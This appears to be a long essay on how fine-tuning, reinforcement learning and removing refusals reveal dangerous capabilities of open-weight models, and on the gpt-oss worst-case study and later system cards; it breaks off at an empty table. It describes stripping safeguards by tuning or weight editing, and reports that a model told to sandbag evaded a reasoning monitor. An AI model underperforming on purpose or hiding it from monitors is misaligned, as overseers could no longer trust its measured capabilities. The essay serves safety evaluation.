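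Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent with 256. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that had not been solved in eight attempts, the score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. An attacker could train this way or keep the early checkpoint.

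A model may also seem to have lost an ability that it has only stopped using. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining three or four numbers to reach a target. They could list every solution, so they knew which ones a model had stopped finding. After long training, Qwen2.5-3B almost never completed solutions that began with certain first moves. When the researchers supplied the first number and operation, the completion rate rose from 1.8 to 21.2 per cent. An earlier checkpoint given the same help reached 11.3 per cent, so further training had made the model better at finishing solutions that it rarely started.

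Their experiment also shows how pass@*k* can exaggerate a gain in ability. The base model solved 22.8 per cent of the puzzles in 256 attempts, and 59.6 per cent after 50 steps of training. But fewer than 3 per cent of the base model's answers were in a valid format, so much of the gain could have come from learning to format its answers. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples in the prompt either, so a better prompt might have raised the cap.

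*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested when reinforcement learning adds ability by controlling what a model saw in pre-training. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 42 per cent when the problems were slightly harder than those in pre-training. It added nothing when pre-training had already covered the problems or when they were much too hard for the model. It also failed when the model had seen almost nothing of a subject, but exposure of just over 1 per cent could be enough for large gains.

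*Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar condition for combining skills. A model that had seen two-part problems during supervised fine-tuning learned to solve three- to five-part ones through reinforcement learning. A model that had not seen two-part problems made no progress, even though it could already do each part alone. An earlier study found that reinforcement learning alone could teach a model to combine skills. The disagreement is unresolved.

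*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new composite abilities by improving the simple steps within them. As in the earlier 20-step example, a model that almost never completes a task can complete it far more often once each step is more reliable, even though no single step is new. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning changed which answers a model gave but not its internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. Both findings could be right, because a model might complete more tasks without any change in those representations.

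Recent surveys no longer offer a single answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls success "highly contingent" and relates it to how close the base model already is to solving the task. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. I would add that it also depends on whether the model can act and get feedback, which matters more for security than for mathematics.

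Yue and colleagues tested models that answer once and are then graded, and they suggest that reinforcement learning might go further if models interacted repeatedly with an environment. A model learning to exploit software does this when it runs a command, reads the error and tries again. Nearly all the evidence on either side comes from puzzles and mathematics, and from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it is a weak basis for setting an upper limit on cyber capabilities.

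### Large gains from few examples

Reinforcement learning has a particular difficulty with tasks that a model never solves. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts, and training weights each one by its advantage:

*advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the group average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chen and colleagues could train on such problems, probably because they gave wrong answers a negative reward instead of comparing them with the group. A few worked solutions from a stronger model can get learning started.

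In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 7 or 8 billion weights in three rounds. In each round, they found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning. Pass@256, averaged over the models and three mathematics benchmarks, rose by 9.8 points. With reinforcement learning alone, it fell by 0.5 points. Results for any single model are noisy because two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and on those one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. A developer who had tried only reinforcement learning would have concluded that the models were at their limit.

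Supervised fine-tuning can also work with little data. *s1*, the best-known example from 2025, collected 59,000 reasoning problems and kept 1,000 for tuning. People often take a large improvement from so few examples as proof that the model already had the ability. They argue that a thousand solutions can't teach a model algebra, so the solutions must have taught it to use the algebra it knew, for example by reasoning longer and checking its work.

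A learner who already has the component skills can learn something new from a small amount of data. A child who can multiply and subtract single digits may learn long division from ten worked examples, even though the child couldn't have done it before in any number of attempts. A set of 1,000 examples selected from 59,000 may also contain more information than its size suggests.

The size of the dataset therefore doesn't settle whether tuning revealed an ability or added it. Comparing the tuned version with many attempts by the starting model is more informative, and by that test, tuning added an ability in Cai and colleagues' result. Either way, such inexpensive tuning makes a safety margin less reliable, because almost anyone who has the weights can afford to tune on 1,000 examples.

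### Knowledge left out of pre-training

If tuning mainly brings out abilities a model gained in pre-training, a developer might make the model safer by leaving hazardous material out of the pre-training data. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model that predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text, removed data on viruses that infect humans.

Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe how researchers tested the result with BioRiskEval, a set of evaluations for biological models. The researchers tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 on related data that didn't include the filtered kind. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one processor, the model predicted the filtered kind of sequence about as well as harmless sequences of a kind it had seen in pre-training. Even without tuning, a simple formula applied to the model's internal signals predicted the effects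 of mutations about as well as a different model whose developers hadn't filtered its data, so some of the information was already in the model.

These findings are about prediction, which is far from making a weapon. Evo 2's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the measured effects of mutations, which Wei and colleagues consider far too low for reliable misuse. The underlying paper, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), covers only Evo 2, and its virulence data come only from influenza A. Evo 2 is also not a language model, so the result doesn't show how quickly a chatbot would relearn facts missing from its training text.

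For language models, filtering pre-training data looks more durable. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents it as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models, and it has held up under much longer tuning than TAR has. But filtering doesn't always lower scores to begin with. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found no clear drop in biology performance from the company's own filtering.

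The two kinds of model may differ because the missing material overlaps more with the remaining material in one than in the other. Related viruses share much of their genetic structure, so a model that has learned about one group already knows most of what it needs to learn about another. The details of a laboratory procedure are harder to infer from related subjects. If a fact appears only in a few specialised papers, a model that never read them has to get it from another source. Filtering also can't stop a capable model from using a document that someone puts in its prompt, so a filtered model needs testing with a search tool as well as with fine-tuning.

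### Hidden, cheaply relearned or absent

Premise 3 depends more on how much effort it takes to obtain an ability than on whether the ability is new. An ability may be hidden, and a better prompt, many attempts or a few examples can bring it out. It may be missing but easy to relearn, because the model already has most of what it needs. Or it may be absent and hard to teach. The invented scores below show how three models with the same initial score could respond to tuning, with 50 per cent treated as dangerous.

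| Examples used in tuning | Hidden | Cheaply relearned | Absent and costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 54 | 22 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 56 | 55 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 60 | 52 |

Password-locked models fit the first column, because fine-tuning on one example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Evo 2's ability to predict the filtered sequences is closer to the second column. Filtered knowledge in language models seems closer to the third, although no experiment has shown that this holds for every hazardous subject.

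If outsiders can't tune a model, its developer should worry most about hidden abilities, since users might reach them with prompts. Once the weights are public, hidden abilities and those that can be relearned with little training are about equally available. Premise 3 is then true only of abilities in the last column, and only for people who can't get the million examples.

An evaluator can estimate which column applies by tuning on increasing amounts of data and plotting the scores. If the training examples contain the facts being tested, new learning will look like hidden ability. A flat curve is harder to interpret than a steep one. It may mean that the ability takes a lot of training to add, that the evaluator chose a poor format, as in the chess experiment, or that the evaluator used only reinforcement learning on tasks the model never solved.

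Teaching an ability also gets easier as stronger models become available to supply examples. In January 2026, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* reported that tuning open models on a stronger model's harmless answers recovered about 40 per cent of the capability gap between them. A developer that classed an ability as too hard to teach would have to check again whenever a stronger model became available to supply examples, even if its own model hadn't changed.

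## Estimating the most dangerous tuned version

Premise 4 is that nobody else will tune the model better than the evaluator did, now or later. No experiment can settle whether this will hold in the future, but a developer can make it more believable for the present by tuning the model to be as dangerous as it can make it before anyone else has the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025, and described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

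Until then, developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, but a determined attacker has little reason to leave that version unchanged. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of the changes a malicious party could make, including fine-tuning.

### The assumed attacker

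The study assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good reinforcement-learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on it. OpenAI acted as this attacker, using its most effective reinforcement-learning methods. Real attackers may be unable to match OpenAI's private methods and data. If so, the score could be higher than their *M*, which is what a developer wants from this kind of test.

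OpenAI tuned the model in two ways. In one, it removed the model's refusals. In the other, it also tried to make the model as skilled as possible in biology or in cyberattacks, with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI did not tune the model for AI self-improvement, the third risk in its Preparedness Framework. The model was far from the High threshold for that risk, and its ordinary training had already included many software and research tasks, so the researchers expected more tuning to add little.

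OpenAI compared the results with its closed model o3 and with leading open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The company had judged o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so if the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was weaker than o3, that version was presumably below High too. The comparison with open-weight models addressed marginal risk, meaning how much the release would add to what attackers could already download.

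### Results in biology

In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI used four main tests, most of them harmless proxies. For all four, the comparison with o3 used a version that didn't refuse.

| Test | Expert baseline | Worst-case gpt-oss and o3 | Worst-case gpt-oss and other open models |
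|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below o3 | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat (Gryphon Free Response) | About 20% | Below o3 | Within noise of all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how (Tacit Knowledge) | 80% | One point above o3 | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Below o3 | Significantly above all three |

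The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After tuning, it scored above the experts' baseline.

According to the study, most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and giving the model a browser, while specialist training helped less. OpenAI had trained the model specifically to find errors in protocols, the task on which it trailed experts most, but it still scored below their 54 per cent. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model didn't help on the know-how test.

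SecureBio ran four more biology tests. On average, the tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio didn't test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking because they came out too late.

The researchers also checked whether removing biology data from pre-training had made gpt-oss safer. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It had not made these cuts for o4-mini, a closed model that performed about as well on general benchmarks. After OpenAI removed refusals from both models, they got similar biology scores.

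This suggests that the cut had little effect, and perhaps that an attacker who put the data back would gain little. But the comparison is indirect, because the two models may differ in many other ways. Halving a dataset also leaves a model many chances to learn facts that appear often. The most direct test would have been to train gpt-oss further on the removed documents, which, according to the study, might produce larger gains than its own tuning did.

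### Results in cybersecurity

The main cyber test was a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find hidden text. OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where an attack takes several connected steps. OpenAI had no human scores but expected a security professional to solve all five ranges and most of the challenges.

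Tuning raised the score on professional challenges slightly, by less than the margin of error, and gpt-oss still scored below o3. On the ranges, every model scored 0 per cent unless it received hints.

Fine-tuning had less capability to bring out in cybersecurity than in biology, because the original gpt-oss never refused in these tests and the browser was of little use. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74 per cent of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 per cent. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools or gave up too early on approaches that were working, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI thinks more cyber training did little because the model had already had extensive training in carrying out long tasks.

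This is good evidence that the training OpenAI tried doesn't fix these problems, but weaker evidence that nothing will. Better scaffolding might correct weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy tool use, as Project Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo. Every model scored zero on the ranges, so they give little help in estimating how far the model is from success. There were also only five ranges. If they were a random sample of similar tasks, five failures would be compatible with success on up to 45 per cent of such tasks, at 95 per cent confidence.

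OpenAI tried several other approaches, including supervised fine-tuning and letting the model choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. It then estimated what an attacker could gain by simply trying again, using the curve

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n = kᵅ*

Here *p* is the success rate of one attempt and *α* accounts for similarity between attempts. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent and this is the formula for pass@*k* given earlier. If it is 0.5, 367 attempts are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. OpenAI fitted the curve to its results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. It considers this feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws, but thinks it would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

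The figure is a rough extrapolation. The curve approaches 100 per cent however hard the challenges are, so it can't show that the model would never solve some of them. The figure is also sensitive to later improvements. If *α* were 0.5, doubling the success rate of a single attempt would reduce the number of attempts needed from 367 to about 85.

### Which errors make the estimate too low

OpenAI lists several limitations, which do not all bias the results in the same direction.

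| Limitation | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Small training sets with gaps, such as no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws | Worst-case score too low |
| Simple tools and scaffolding | Worst-case score too low |
| No additional pre-training | Worst-case score too low |
| Rival open models tested without worst-case tuning | Advantage of gpt-oss over them too large |
| Proxy tasks and noisy scores | Either direction |

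An attacker with better training data, better scaffolding or the documents filtered out of pre-training might get closer to *M* than OpenAI did. The study doesn't estimate how much each would add, and the gains could combine.

Leaving the rival models untuned doesn't change gpt-oss's score, but it makes gpt-oss's lead over them look too large. Suppose tuned gpt-oss scores 5 points above an untuned rival, and the same tuning would raise the rival's score by 4. Releasing gpt-oss then gives attackers a 1-point advantage, not a 5-point one. Correcting this error would lower OpenAI's estimate of marginal risk and strengthen the case for release.

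A marginal comparison can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each new open model is only 3 points more capable than the best one already available, every developer can say its release adds little, but after ten releases the best open model is 30 points more capable. The study warns that a series of small steps could bring open models to High or Critical and recommends considering absolute risk too.

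The study's main biology result comes from a single training run, so it gives little evidence of how much results would vary between teams. The study also suggests that assembling some of the training data took more expertise than a novice has. This helps put an upper limit on what novices could gain by tuning a model themselves, but an expert might publish a tuned version that novices could download.

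### An outside review of the method

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Its main concern was how OpenAI drew its conclusion from the test scores. OpenAI's argument relied on o3 being below the High capability threshold, but o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time. The exception was ProtocolQA, so an error in that test could have greatly affected the conclusion.

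METR therefore asked for further checks on ProtocolQA and for training on material more like it, and OpenAI did both. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test, which had overestimated performance, and reran all the models.

METR also asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them or explain how it chose them. Without them, outsiders can't tell how far below the thresholds the tuned model scored. They know only that it scored below o3 on most tests and that o3 was close to High. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field even after this tuning.

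METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight as implemented and one as partly addressed. OpenAI followed five of the seven recommendations on elicitation, but two of the six on additional tests. Under the narrow limits OpenAI set for the review, recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR's confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says its conclusions didn't change, although it removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request.

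The review also left out attackers with more money than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result. Someone with a small budget could then start from that version. The relevant budget for *M* therefore includes what others have already spent on versions they published.

### Versions with and without refusals

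OpenAI's zero on Gryphon Free Response raises the question of how much refusals hide in other models. Researchers at FAR.AI measured this in two families of open models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a released model and the same model without its safeguards. They estimate effective dangerous capabilities as

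*accuracy × compliance*

where accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that Che and colleagues used. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The researchers use two separate sets of questions because they know of no public test that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could itself be dangerous.

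In the Llama-3 family, accuracy on the biology part of WMDP rose from about 55 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85 per cent in the 405-billion-parameter model. Removing safeguards hardly changed accuracy at any size, but it greatly increased compliance. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests, while versions without safeguards answered up to 95 per cent. If the smallest and largest models both reached 95 per cent compliance, their scores (accuracy multiplied by compliance) would be about 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards, most models scored below 0.05 regardless of size.

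The safety gap therefore grows with model size, and the researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion weights. The gap grows mainly because larger models know more, while refusals hide nearly all of that knowledge at every size. This doesn't mean larger models have a larger elicitation gap. The researchers measured accuracy from the probabilities of the four answer options, so a model that would have refused still got a score. On such a test, unlike on Gryphon Free Response, the refusing version scores nearly the same as the non-refusing one.

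The formula is also crude. A model that answers every request but knows nothing scores 0.25, because guessing gets 25 per cent on a test with four options. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model is as good at dangerous questions as at the harmless ones in WMDP. If it is worse at them, the formula overstates the danger, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. They studied only two model families, whose developers had not tried to make the safeguards resist tampering.

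How an evaluator removes refusals can also change the result. When the researchers used fine-tuning, the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models. A second method, which edits the weights without further training, had almost no effect on quality. The multiple-choice scores didn't show this difference. An evaluator who used only fine-tuning and then tested written answers would underestimate what someone could get by editing the weights. OpenAI's reinforcement learning seems to have avoided most of this damage in gpt-oss, since refusals fell to nearly zero while scores on general benchmarks held up.

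*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, adds that the researchers' small datasets may not fully reveal a model's dangerous capabilities. Their non-refusing versions correspond to OpenAI's first kind of tuning. They didn't also train the models to get better at the dangerous tasks, so the safety gap doesn't estimate how far *M* lies above the released version's score.

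### Why the estimate ages

OpenAI warns that determined attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss after its release to bypass refusals or make it more harmful. They could use methods developed after August 2025, and OpenAI can't recall the copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that favours keeping advanced models open under suitable safeguards, considers openness risky when nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it.

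Better methods, tools and training examples can make a worst-case estimate too low, and so can cheaper computing, because it lets more people afford the attacker's budget. If the price of a given amount of tuning halved every year, a job that cost $1 million in 2025 would cost $125,000 in 2028.

OpenAI's additional methods raised gpt-oss's cybersecurity scores by at most four points, but Project Naptime's scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows by 66 points, and Cai and colleagues' training method added nearly 10 points in mathematics. Averaging these gains would be meaningless because they come from different models and tasks. To decide how much to allow for better methods, a developer would need to know the best score that one set of weights reaches with each year's methods over several years, and none of these studies measured that.

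The yearly gain from new tuning methods is unknown, and it matters a great deal when the margin is small. Suppose the most dangerous version a developer can make scores 40 per cent on a test where danger begins at 50. The model would reach that threshold in five years if new methods add 2 points a year, but in one year if they add 10. The developer has to choose between these assumptions before publishing the weights.

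One reason to worry less is that attackers can switch to newer models. *Beyond the Binary* describes open-weight models as catching up with closed ones in only a few months. By the time someone finds a much better way to tune gpt-oss, a newer open model may be more dangerous even without that method. The old weights would then add little risk beyond what the newer model already poses, even if they have become more dangerous. This argument doesn't apply to the strongest open model, since attackers have no better open model to switch to.

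Open models have also improved so much that a comparison with o3 would no longer be reassuring. The Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models overall but did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026). OpenAI classed GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity. Moonshot's results are self-reported and don't measure the ability to attack software, but they make it hard to assume that a leading open model is well below High.

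### Tests of other open models

Few developers seem to test open models in a way that reflects how people can modify them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. These totals don't show whether the developers of Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek or Mistral models ran their own worst-case tuning.

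In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for its models. Meta said it had evaluated Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but didn't report its methods or results. As far as the researchers knew, neither Meta nor Alibaba, which develops Qwen, had tested its models after removing the safeguards.

Some of these models also have little protection against later tuning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists GLM-4.6 as a frontier model with fully released weights and no tamper-resistant safeguards. Without such safeguards, tests of the refusing version are an even weaker guide to what a determined attacker could obtain, so a worst-case test is more useful.

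Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion weights small enough to run on one consumer graphics processor. According to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), the company said it had evaluated the model under its own safety framework for open-weight releases. The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. An evaluation under a framework could include worst-case tuning or only tests of the finished model, and the list of risks isn't enough to tell which.

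A risk assessment of a closed deployment is even less informative about open weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found that the remaining risks of using Muse Spark within Meta AI, its assistant, were acceptable. In October 2026, Meta released the weights of another model in the series, Muse Spark Open, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Even if the two models had identical weights, the earlier assessment wouldn't cover the open release, because people who download the weights can retrain them.

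## What developers and laws require for later versions

Between late May and late September 2026, Anthropic published at least six system cards, the reports on safety testing that accompany its models. A company releasing models at that pace can hardly repeat every laboratory-planning trial and hacking exercise each time, so developers must decide which versions to test and which earlier results still apply. Laws in Europe and the United States now put some limits on those decisions.

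### Which versions developers test

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's dangerous-capability evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". OpenAI warns that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could reveal capabilities its tests did not. The card names prompting and scaffolding as elicitation methods. For the biology tests, it doesn't mention training a version on the tasks themselves, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss a year earlier. The results are therefore evidence about premise 1, that the score is close to the tested version's ability, but very little evidence about the other three premises.

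To correct for refusals, OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer on the tests for its High threshold in biology, and reported the result beside the original score.

| Biology test | OpenAI's threshold (%) | Astra's score (%) | With refusals counted as correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
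| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

The correction changed the verdict only on the know-how test. That test has 60 questions, so the figures imply that Astra answered 38 correctly and refused 16. SecureBio's method, which leaves out refused questions, would give 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, also above the threshold. OpenAI calls the corrected score a conservative upper bound. It bounds what the same weights would have scored on the same questions, with the same prompts, without refusals, but a version tuned for virology could score higher.

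For the tests of its Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI also used a helpful-only version.

| Test | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two of the tests and worse on the third, so a developer can't assume that removing refusals always raises the score. Testing both versions and keeping the higher score, as OpenAI did for the protein test, is a sensible precaution. But that score, like Anthropic's "capability ceiling" for Opus 5, covers only versions the developer had made for other purposes.

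Outside testers also receive particular versions. OpenAI gave SecureBio a pre-release checkpoint and a helpful-only one, with the safeguard classifiers switched off. These classifiers are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. SecureBio's knowledge-test scores came from the pre-release checkpoint, while its best result on evading the screening of DNA orders came from the helpful-only one, so the full set of results doesn't describe any single version of Astra.

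Anthropic has compared checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 to look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. According to the company's account, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations of the model. They came from two partly trained snapshots, as well as the final snapshot and a helpful-only one. Another Claude model graded the transcripts for sandbagging, and a researcher reviewed everything it flagged. They found no explicit sandbagging. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate would be below about 0.3 per cent, but only if the grader recognised every instance.

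That condition is harder to meet with newer models. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra. Astra was following instructions, so these results don't show that it would sandbag unasked. But they make fine-tuning more valuable as a check on premise 1, because reading transcripts is no longer enough.

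Outside testers often have too little time for that. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before its release, with 10 business days of access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

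### The same weights with different safeguards

A developer can change what users get without changing the weights. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards, and summarises their cyber abilities together. For the previous pair, Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5 resisted attacks while working as an agent, and applied the results "by extension" to Fable 5.

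This kind of reuse is sound for capabilities. If two products have the same weights, there is only one *s(t)*, and the developer needs only premise 1. Reuse is less sound for behaviour, because safeguards outside the model change how a product responds. The results for the less protected product can then serve as a cautious estimate for the other, but not the reverse.

Safeguards can also prevent customers from testing the model they selected. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. A customer who tested the hacking ability of Opus 5.5 would therefore mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. Anthropic plans to give verified security professionals broader access to the newer model, which will increase the capability available to them without any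 further training.

Anthropic's own cyber tests measure the model behind those safeguards. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 equals or beats Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its system card. In response, it adopted what it calls a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. With this margin, the classifiers block more borderline requests. It is different from the margin between a measured score and a danger threshold, and it would offer no protection if somebody stole the weights.

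A new product can change a model's tools and running time without changing its weights. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent product doesn't raise *s(t)*, which already assumes the best tools. But the original tests may have used weaker tools or shorter runs than the product uses, so the measured score can be too low.

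OpenAI also notes that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. A reader who compares two system cards may find different scores for the same model name and not know whether the weights changed, the test changed, or the difference is due to chance.

### Comparing a new model with a stronger one

Anthropic has based many of its recent verdicts on comparisons between models. In May 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond its most capable model, and a month later it said much the same of Claude Sonnet 5. Across its biology tests, Anthropic found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to place Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, so Anthropic kept Opus 5.5 below CB-2 as well.

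thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts this reasoning for an earlier case. If Mythos did not pass a threshold and Opus 5 is about as capable, then Opus 5 doesn't pass it either. He adds a condition that is easy to overlook: someone has to confirm that a faster model at half the price doesn't change the answer. A lower price matters because it gives every attacker more attempts for the same money.

The comparison uses a slightly different form of premise 2. It assumes that if two tested versions score alike, the most dangerous versions people could make from each would also be about equally dangerous. This assumption can fail, for example in cybersecurity. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber evaluations. According to thezvi, this was partly because Anthropic had deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks. When a version scores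 low because it lacked such training, the score is weak evidence about a version that gets it.

About two months after Opus 5, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it describes as an upgrade and which matched or beat Mythos 5.1. An upgrade doesn't necessarily share its predecessor's base model, so new pre-training may explain some of the improvement. Even so, anyone who had treated Opus 5's cyber scores as a limit for its successors would soon have been wrong.

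### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, on a simulated attack on a computer network. The earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one in 6 of 10. These results alone don't establish that a little more training doubled the success rate.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two checkpoints were equally good. There were 9 successes in 20 attempts. If they had fallen at random, the probability that exactly *x* of them belonged to the first checkpoint would be

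*C(10, x) · C(10, 9 − x) / C(20, 9)*

For *x* = 3, this is 0.150. Adding the probabilities for smaller values of *x* gives 0.185. An equally uneven split in favour of the first checkpoint is just as likely, so the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.37. Two equally capable checkpoints would therefore produce a gap at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons. Eight successes for the newer checkpoint would still have given a *p*-value of 0.07, and only nine or ten would have met the usual 0.05 standard.

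The experiment doesn't show that the checkpoints were equal either. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, an evaluator would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Under either explanation, the first result is not an upper bound. If the difference was real, a later version of the model was about twice as likely to succeed. If it was luck, the best estimate for both checkpoints is 9 out of 20, or 45 per cent, and the first result was too low even for the checkpoint that produced it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 3 out of 10 is about 7 to 65 per cent, which includes the newer checkpoint's result.

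A developer who wanted to use the first result as a limit would also have to say what it limits. At a 30 per cent success rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of completing the attack at least once. The two checkpoints would be about equally useful to that person, even if the second is better.

### When a developer has to test again

In their first safety policies, the large developers set numerical requirements for later versions using effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in efficiency. If a new method gets the same performance from half the computing, a model trained with it counts as having twice the effective compute of one trained with the old method on the same amount of computing.

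| Policy | New tests after growth in effective compute | New tests after other progress |
|---|---|---|
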